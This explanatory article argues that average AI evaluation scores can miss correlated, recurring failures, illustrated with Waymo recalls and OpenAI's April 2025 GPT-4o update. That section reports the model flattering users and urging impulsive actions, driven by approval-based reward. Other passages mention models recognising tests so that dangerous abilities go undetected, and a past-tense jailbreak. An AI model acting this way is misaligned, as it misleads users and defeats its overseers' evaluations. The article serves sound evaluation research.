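# Do AI evaluation scores for typical behaviour miss risks that recur across deployments?

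## What an average score says and what it leaves out

An AI evaluation tests an AI system under set conditions. Developers, customers and public bodies run evaluations to find out how well a system works and how often it does harm. They usually report the result as one number, such as the share of questions a language model answers correctly, the share of dangerous requests it refuses, or the number of crashes a driverless car has per million miles. Companies and customers often decide whether to release or buy a system based on that number.

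After evaluation, an AI system is used in many deployments at once. A deployment is one real use setting, such as a customer's product, an office or a vehicle, and a popular model runs in thousands of them. A model with a blind spot makes the same mistake in every deployment where the matching situation comes up, whereas a clerk's blind spot affects only one desk. Operators of driverless taxis have had to recall the software of whole fleets over a single repeated mistake. A system can have an excellent average score and still have a fault of this kind. Whether that matters depends on how the failures are distributed.

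### From test cases to a decision

An evaluator starts with test cases, such as 1,000 questions with known answers or 1,000 requests that the model should refuse. The model responds to each case once or several times. Repeated runs are useful because language models choose their words partly at random and may respond differently to the same input. A program with an answer key, a person or another AI model then marks each response as a pass or a fail. The average score is the share of test cases that the model passes (or fails), with every case weighted equally. One failure in 1,000 cases gives a failure rate of 0.1%.

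A threshold is the score a system must reach before someone releases, buys or approves it. If a buyer sets the threshold at a 99.5% pass rate, a system that fails one test in 1,000 qualifies, whatever that failure is. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that scores on benchmarks, which are fixed, reusable sets of test cases, can become "de facto deployment justifications" and still miss the failures that matter most in practice. Their paper is a perspective article and does not measure how often this happens.

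An average score can estimate two different things, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes in *New Report*, its 2026 summary of a statistical guide for evaluators. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test holds only a sample of that universe. Some pairs of models therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the relevant measure for setting a threshold for real use.

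NIST also gives an example of two equal averages with different patterns of errors. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, results varied more between questions and less between runs of the same question. On the logic problems, the models more often got a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Trying again can help a user when a model's answers vary between runs, but it does little when the model consistently gets the question wrong.

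An average failure rate doesn't show each input's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the input produces a given behaviour, estimated by sampling the model many times. Across 1,000 inputs, a rate of 0.1% may mean that every input fails once in 1,000 tries, or that one input fails every time and the others never fail.

### Rare failures, severe failures and failures that come together

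A recurring failure is one that happens whenever a certain kind of input or situation, called its trigger, arises in any deployment of the system. An input that fails every time is one example. Suppose a trigger appears in one out of 50,000 uses. A test of 1,000 cases drawn from ordinary use has about a 2% chance of including it, so the failure will almost certainly not affect the score. At a million uses a day, the failure still happens about 20 times daily.

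Equal weighting also hides severity. If 999 failures cost their victims a dollar each and one costs $100,000, that one failure accounts for 99% of the harm. A new version of the system that halves the trivial failures and doubles the grave ones would cut the failure rate by about half while nearly doubling the harm. The danger from rare cases at the extreme end of a distribution, whether of likelihood of failure or of severity, is usually called tail risk.

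Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The comparison with chance matters because two unreliable systems will often fail together by accident. Tieman and Markou (2026) measure correlated failure for pairs of models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They take the answers on which at least one model of the pair is wrong, count how often both give the same wrong answer, subtract the agreement expected by chance, and divide by the largest possible excess. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. The same logic applies to two uses of a single model.

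Failures can recur without being correlated. If the trigger that turns up once in 50,000 uses occurs at random, it causes about 20 failures a day, with no unusually bad days. Failures cluster when something brings the trigger to many users at once, such as a new tax form that everybody asks about in the same week, or when a faulty update changes the model for all users overnight. Both are more likely to matter in a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same AI system or on systems that make similar errors.

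### One failure rate, three kinds of day

If a system has a failure rate p of 0.1% and handles N = 1,000,000 uses a day, the expected number of failures is Np, or 1,000 a day. How much the daily count varies around 1,000 depends on r, the correlation between failures in any two uses.

Each use either fails or does not, and on its own it contributes a variance of p (1 − p). Each ordered pair of different uses adds a covariance of r p (1 − p), and there are N (N − 1) such pairs. The variance of the daily total is therefore

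N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r].

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. It comes from surveys and medical trials in which people from one village or hospital resemble one another, and the same expression appears in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*. Because the correlation is multiplied by group size, even a small correlation matters in a large group. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 widens the standard error by only 4% in groups of ten people but more than triples it in groups of 1,000, and an AI system used a million times a day has a far larger group than that.

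| Correlation r | Mean failures a day | Standard deviation | Chance that a second use fails, given that one has failed | Days with more than 5,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 32 | 0.1% | practically never |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.2% | about 1 in 150 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 31,600 | 100% | 1 in 1,000, each with a million failures |

Few people would notice a correlation of 0.001 between two customers' failures, but across a million uses it makes the standard deviation of the number of failures about 30 times as large as it would be if uses were independent. If each use fails with probability p and the correlation is r, the chance that two uses both fail is r p (1 − p) + p², a formula that analysts of loan defaults also use (it appears in *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019)). When p and r are both 0.001, that chance is about two in a million, against one in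 a million for independent uses. Knowing that one use failed therefore raises the chance that another did from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

The figure of one day in 150 assumes a beta-binomial model, because the correlation alone does not determine the whole distribution. In this model, a common choice for clustered yes-or-no data, the failure rate varies from day to day around its mean. About one day in ten then has fewer than 100 failures, so an operator who watched a quiet week could easily overestimate the system's reliability. The false impression is far stronger when r is 1, because on average nothing fails on 999 days out of 1,000 and everything fails on the remaining day.

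Suppose an evaluator tests this system on 1,000 unrelated cases, from different users, days and topics. Each case fails with probability 0.1% regardless of r. The expected number of failures is one in all three rows of the table, and the spread around it is also the same, because r only affects cases that share a cause and no two of these do. Running all the cases in one afternoon doesn't solve this, because if they share a cause and r is 1, the test will show no failures 999 times in 1,000. To estimate r, an evaluator has to test related cases deliberately.

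### What a clean test rules out

A system that passes every test can still have a nonzero failure rate. By the rule of three, if m independent tests produce no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/m. A system with failure rate p passes all m tests with probability (1 − p)^m, which drops to 5% when p is close to 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

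Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of zero complication rates, for samples of more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule for side effects that no trial participant has had, and also applies it to subgroups such as a single age band.

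If a system passes 1,000 test cases without a failure, its failure rate could thus still be as high as 0.3%. That would mean 30,000 failures in ten million uses, or ten days of use in the example. The example system, whose true failure rate is 0.1%, has about a 37% chance of completing such a test without a failure. To support a claim of fewer than one failure per million uses, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

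A perfect score rules out less when it covers only a small subgroup. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases concern medicine doses, a model that passes all 50 could still fail 6% of such questions. Repeated runs can also mislead. If an evaluator asks a model 100 questions ten times each and it answers each question the same way every time, the 1,000 responses contain only 100 independent results. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%.

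The figure of 30,000 is only an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug-safety specialists have noticed that the rule can overstate the frequency of unseen side effects. The rule already depends on the test cases resembling future uses, and narrower answers need further assumptions, as in the methods that forecast rare failures by extrapolating from the elicitation probabilities in a small test.

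### When the average is enough

There is a good case for mostly ignoring the correlation between failures. If every failure does the same harm h, the expected total harm in a day is N p h. The correlation r doesn't affect this total, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the parts depend on one another. Over a long enough period, a system with correlated failures does the same total damage as one with independent failures at the same rate, and a system with half the failure rate does half the damage. If some failures do more harm than others, the evaluator can weight each failure by its harm and still take an average. A buyer who rejects the system with the lower average harm because of one memorable fault may well end up with more harm.

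Sharing one model also has a benefit that the variance formula leaves out. When many insurers build their risk calculations on one general-purpose model, an error in it affects all those calculations at once, but a single repair by the provider helps every insurer that adopts the corrected version, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes. Separate systems with separate faults would each need their own repair. The correction can also cause problems, for example if it raises the estimated flood risk in one region and several insurers cut back cover there in the same month.

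The case for the average assumes that harms add up, which is not true when simultaneous failures do more than proportional harm. Suppose damage grows with the square of the daily number of failures, as it might if many errors at once overwhelmed the people who correct them. Expected damage is then proportional to the variance of that number plus the square of its mean. In the worked example, the average score is the same throughout, but expected damage is twice as high at r = 0.001 as for independent failures, and about 1,000 times as high at r = 1.

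Insurers face a version of this problem, since they can pay for many separate accidents far more easily than for one that affects every client. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could bear one $400 million loss, but not thousands of claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* quotes him calling this a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that ordinary insurance copes badly with such risk because losses are no longer independent, and a premium that covered the worst simultaneous loss would be higher than clients would plausibly pay.

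So far this is mostly a worry about the future. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the evidence suggests that accumulation risk, the insurers' term for one cause that produces losses for many policyholders at once, is currently low or manageable through exclusions. The paper expects this to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* contains no claims data, and it acknowledges that its thesis would be undermined if a large provider failure caused widespread losses without significantly disrupting the insurance market.

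Additivity also breaks down when the same people bear the failures each time. Suppose a million people each use the example system once a day. If the failures are random, each person sees one about every 1,000 days and is little affected. If they hit the same 1,000 people every day, the system never works for those people. A chart of daily failures would then show exactly 1,000 every day, and only a breakdown by person would reveal the problem.

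Finally, attackers can exploit a predictable failure. The average score reflects how often a trigger turns up in ordinary use, but an attacker who has found the trigger can supply it at will. A phrase that occurs once in a million normal requests then causes the failure every time, in every deployment of the same model. Predictability also helps defenders, because a fault with a known trigger is much easier to reproduce and repair than one that occurs at random, so a lot depends on whether attackers or defenders find the trigger first.

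### The limits of testing before release

All of these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by over 100 experts, concludes that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It calls this mismatch the "evaluation gap". According to the report, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, partly because multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut.

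Models with good scores can also behave badly. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Results like these motivate deployment simulation, in which a developer takes past real conversations, regenerates the replies with a new model, and estimates how often that model will misbehave after release.

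No list of test cases covers every way of failing. Researchers got past the safety training of some models by putting a harmful request in the past tense, which a test made only of present-tense requests would have missed. According to the report, when one model powers many applications, a fault in it can spread to all of them, and repairs after release are difficult because they disrupt the work of everyone who depends on the model. This difficulty weakens the hope that one repair could fix every application, but doesn't rule it out.

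Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Adding test cases doesn't solve this problem, because even ten million would only give a very precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

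## Robotaxis that crash less but repeat the same mistakes

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But between December 2025 and November 2026 it issued five safety recalls over specific mistakes, and in three of those cases several cars had made the same mistake.

### The crash record

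Waymo's own latest figures cover the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had about 182 injury crashes (0.67 per million miles), 82% fewer than the estimated 1,023 (3.77 per million miles) for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers.

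Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it divides the crashes in police records by the miles people drive in the same counties. It raises the human injury figure because drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since crash rates vary a lot between districts. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

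Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out freeways, covers five cities that get little snow, and pools all the software versions that have driven without a human driver. Waymo doesn't give a separate rate for fatal crashes because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a reliable one.

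The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a similar advantage when it studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes. Results differed between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

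IIHS president David Harkey said that the federal reporting system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Other driverless car companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but gives no crash rates.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues instead that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The recalls partly illustrate his point.

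### Five recalls in a year

| Recall | Trigger | Known events | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | School bus stopped with red lights flashing or stop arm out | 12 traffic citations, no collisions | 3,067 | Software update, finished in November 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Deep water on a road with a higher speed limit | 1 car entered a flood | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final repair to follow |
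| June 2026 | Freeway construction zone | 13 cars entered | 3,871 | Software update, finished in June |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | 11 incidents, no collisions | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a software repair is ready |
| November 2026 | Police officer directing traffic by hand | 1 collision | 4,488 | Software update, finished in November |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school bus fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users. This affected an older feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, the software sometimes judged that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and drove it on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature had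 not caused this problem before.

The first event Waymo knows of happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed a correction on every car between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event. Schools counted more violations than the 12 citations in the filing, with 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

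The flood recall resulted from a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car encountered deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep but only slowed the car. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and nobody was hurt. Waymo restricted driving the same day in areas and weather with a high risk of floods.

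The construction zone events came in clusters. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. That is thirteen events in 38 days, or about one every three days. If the events had been independent, the chance of five or more on a given day would have been about one in 34,000. The failures were almost certainly correlated, because one closed ramp can present the same trigger to every Waymo car that takes the route that night.

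Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and all cars had the new software by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another case, a car briefly used the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

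The second November recall stems from a crash on 8 May 2026. A car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

### Why one event can mean a recall of every car

In its school bus, flood and construction zone filings, Waymo estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. In an ordinary recall, only some cars may have it, for example because the carmaker fitted a bad part for a few weeks. The recalled Waymo cars all run the same driving software, or closely related versions, so a car in Phoenix is likely to make the same mistake as one in Atlanta if it meets the same situation. One Waymo car entering a flood is therefore good evidence about how the other 3,790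 would behave, whereas one human driver passing a school bus is almost no evidence about the next driver.

NHTSA used similar reasoning when it opened its first investigation after a single filmed incident in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) inferred that similar incidents were likely. A single fault can also affect more cars now than in May 2025, when a recall over collisions with obstacles in the road covered only 1,212 vehicles.

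A shared fault doesn't cause a failure at every opportunity. Most school bus encounters passed without incident even while the faulty release was running, because a failure required both a stopped school bus and a misjudgment by the software about whether the car was blocking it.

### Whether the school bus repair worked

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered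 "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

The recall addressed a fault in which a car moved on because it seemed to be blocking a bus. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this happened again. This time, the car stayed where it was until a person gave it wrong information. The first repair may therefore have worked as Waymo designed it to and still not have been enough, because a car could fail in the same way at a stopped school bus for a different reason. The wrong answer may have been one person's mistake. It may also have come from an unclear video image or a badly worded question, in which case it could recur wherever the cars ask for help. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause and is also looking into other incidents in Austin, including one two days later.

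NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with a review of 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

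Without the total, "a majority" fits either a good repair or a bad one. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair, and about 25 school weeks followed before the summer. If the cars met the same number of school buses each week and NHTSA's count runs to the end of the school year, a repair with no effect would leave about 74% of incidents after it. Under the same assumptions, a share of 51% would mean that the weekly rate fell by about 60%, and a share of 90% would mean that it more than tripled. Better reporting by schools could also have raised the later count, since Austin was by then watching Waymo's cars closely.

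Incidents continued after the repair, so it was at best partial. The freeway recalls followed a similar pattern. An update for construction zones came in June, but 11 more incidents occurred in closed lanes in the autumn.

### Many cars stopping at once

The risk to children from illegally passing school buses grows roughly in proportion to the number of violations. The harm from the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco did not follow this pattern. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026), a fire cut the power to traffic lights and Waymo cars stalled at the dark signals, blocking streets and holding up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

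Other drivers can go around one stalled taxi, but when dozens stall in the same part of a city, they also block the detours and need the same recovery crews. Suppose ten crews each need half an hour per car. If 63 cars stall on 63 different days, they block the road for a total of about 32 hours. If they all stall at once, the last three are cleared after three and a half hours, and the total rises to about 116 hours. The number of failures and the failure rate per mile are the same in both cases. The extra harm comes from the correlation between failures, which increases the variance of the daily count but not its mean.

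A crash rate may not reflect any of this. According to an article on The Verge Today (2026), blocked intersections and delayed emergency vehicles rarely show up in the data that Waymo must report to the government. The article also mentions a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo's statistics include collisions with its stopped cars, but not the time that other people lose stuck behind them.

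Testing one car at one dark traffic light would reveal little about an outage like this, even if repeated thousands of times. An evaluator would have to simulate many cars reaching dark traffic lights at once, with a realistic number of remote staff and recovery crews, and measure how long the streets stay blocked. A software update could make another such event less likely, but it would not move cars that are already stuck.

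### What crash statistics could have shown

The school bus fault caused no collisions, so it did not affect any crash rate. Even a few collisions would have been hard to detect in those rates. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. One such crash adds about 0.004 to an injury rate of 0.67 per million miles. If ten more people had been seriously injured beside school buses, Waymo could still have reported 78% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

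Pooling miles across software releases and cities made the fault even less visible. The faulty release was in wide use for about 18 million miles, or 7% of the total through June 2026. Austin and Atlanta, where schools recorded the violations, account for 11% of the miles. Austin has 19 recorded violations but the lowest injury-crash rate of the five cities, at 0.52 per million miles.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so the freeway faults could not have shown up in it, even if one had caused a fatal collision in a construction zone. The flooded car was empty, and nobody was hurt. The collision after the officer's hand signal was the only one of these events that a crash count was likely to include, and it would have appeared as one intersection crash among many, with no indication that a hidden police officer had caused it. The IIHS study ends in 2024, before any of the events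 in the five recalls.

Waymo tests each candidate software release against acceptance criteria and uses the crash record afterwards as a check. It doesn't claim that these statistics show whether a particular release is safe. The August 2025 release presumably met the acceptance criteria.

The crash rate is still the right number for some decisions, such as whether a city should allow driverless taxis at all. Human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, and a city official should give that figure far more weight than the five recalls, which involve one reported collision and one car lost to a flood. The Austin school district made a narrower request, that Waymo keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they obeyed the law. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.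 In its reply, the company cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries, which doesn't measure how often its cars pass a stopped bus.

### Failures per school bus encounter

More relevantly, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and are better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers do set a low standard. By one survey-based estimate, they illegally pass stopped school buses about 42 million times a year in the US, or roughly 14 times per million miles, given that Americans drive about three trillion miles a year.

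Whether Waymo does better than human drivers depends heavily on which miles are counted. Its 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 14 million miles at two million miles a week. That is about 0.9 per million miles, which makes the cars look about 16 times better than human drivers. But the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta come from schools in two cities with only about 11% of Waymo's miles. Over the roughly 15 weeks from the start of the school year to early December, that share would be about 3.3 million miles. The rate would then be about eight per million, and Waymo's advantage would shrink to less than a factor of two. Neither comparison is fair, because the human miles include long freeway trips where no school bus stops, and schools don't record every violation.

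Counting failures per encounter removes most of these problems. If "thousands" means 3,000 encounters a week, Waymo's cars had about 21,000 encounters during the seven weeks of citations, or one citation for every 1,750 encounters. If only a tenth of those encounters involved a bus with its red lights on and a car that had to stop, the rate was one in 175. Peña's statement doesn't define an encounter, so it doesn't resolve this tenfold difference.

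The same calculation gives some support to Waymo's claim of improvement. Having no citations since March means having none in about 20 school weeks, or 60,000 encounters at the same assumed pace. By the rule of three, the citation rate is probably below one in 20,000, far lower than in the autumn of 2025. But only violations seen by a camera or a police officer can lead to citations, so the violation rate could be several times higher.

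To compare Waymo with people, an evaluator would also need to know how often human drivers stop when they should, and the 42 million figure counts only failures. The school bus camera footage that showed six vehicles passing the bus in Austin could show how many others stopped, allowing a comparison of Waymo and human drivers at the same stops on the same mornings. NHTSA could also answer its question about the repair by comparing failures per encounter before and after it.

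Such a test needs far less driving than a crash comparison. About 3,000 stops in a row without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, and Waymo's cars may meet that many school buses in a week. The company could test each new release on that many recorded or simulated stops before installing it on thousands of cars, with a separate threshold for school buses so that good results elsewhere couldn't make up for failures there. A test like this in August 2025 would probably have found the fault, provided it included cases in which the car seemed to be in the bus's way.

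Someone has to think of the trigger first, though. School buses are an obvious choice because every US state has a law about them. A police officer who disappears behind passing traffic for a few seconds is much harder to anticipate. Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles before a crash revealed that fault.

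## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. This fault could appear in almost any personal conversation, whereas Waymo's school bus fault could appear only when a car met a school bus. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had done well in nearly all of the company's tests.

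### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" as a joke, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of the model's replies also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

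By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

### What the checks measured

OpenAI puts its updates through four main kinds of checks before release. The last is an A/B test, in which the company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

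| Check | What it measured | Result for this update | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Average scores on fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding and chat | Generally good | No evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Replies to malicious users and to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide | Among the best of the candidates | They focused on people seeking to do harm, not on ordinary users seeking approval |
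| Expert spot checks | The impressions of staff who spent time talking to the model | Some testers said it felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
| Small A/B tests | Average approval and usage in a small group of users | Users liked it | The result favoured the launch |

The engineers had built many versions of the update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B tests, users preferred the responses from one of these versions, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

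The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. The model's replies prolonged conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI suspected sycophancy before the launch and could have tested for it.

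Such a test would have required little grading. Suppose the old version flattered users in 10% of conversations where they proposed a bad idea, and HH did so in 20%. Graders who read about 200 of these conversations from each version would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

OpenAI instead had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of its testers' subjective impressions. It launched the model and later said this was the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) writes that AI researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. He considers the release a mistake rather than a deliberate attempt to keep people hooked.

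One case doesn't show that expert doubts should always override good test results. Testers may feel uneasy about many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often that happens. A record of past doubts and how each release turned out would show how much weight to give testers' doubts.

### How approval became a reward

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

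The update also changed how the model used memory (stored information about each user) and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can amplify a small bias in the reward. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If every flattering reply earns δ more reward than every honest one, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(βδ).

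Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its replies to bad ideas before training. Flattery scores one point below honesty on the main signal but three points above it on users' clicks. If clicks get 20% of the weight, flattery's net advantage δ is −0.2, and training with β = 5 cuts flattery to about 8%. If clicks get 30%, δ is +0.2 and flattery rises to about 40%. At 25%, the two signals cancel out and flattery stays at 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few modest changes could together turn a penalty for flattery into a reward.

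In the same model, training has little effect where the AI is already confident whatever the user believes, because it can't move a probability near 0% or 100% very far. Flattery should therefore grow most on questions of judgement, where people ask for advice, and show up less in maths and coding tests, which have answer keys.

Because one model served ordinary ChatGPT users everywhere, the change reached all of them within two days. Users could also trigger the flattery by doing something as common as sharing a plan, a grievance or a piece of writing.

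### A missing test or a misleading one

One explanation for the failure is that OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The other explanation is that the A/B tests measured immediate approval, which flattery tends to raise. If a user gets praise for a bad idea, clicks thumbs-up and comes back the next day, the failure counts as a success and raises the average.

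Neither explanation involves a rare event that a small sample missed. If one reply in ten is sycophantic, the chance that 100 random replies include none is about one in 38,000. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely, which would have strengthened the case for the launch.

Experiments on users support the second explanation. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a Stanford team's tests of 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In the team's experiments with 2,405 people, participants were up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict after a single sycophantic exchange, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* quotes the study's statement that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".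 Making the tone more neutral while keeping the content didn't change the effect, so a company that only changed its chatbot's tone could leave most of the problem in place.

Meta observed a similar conflict in its own chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted "love" reactions (heart emojis). In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the one with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the one with none, but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. With too much weight on hearts, models could end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract them. The researchers didn't measure sycophancy, but their results show that user approval can rise while helpfulness and safety fall.

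People don't always prefer agreement, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of that difference came from cases in which the user was right.

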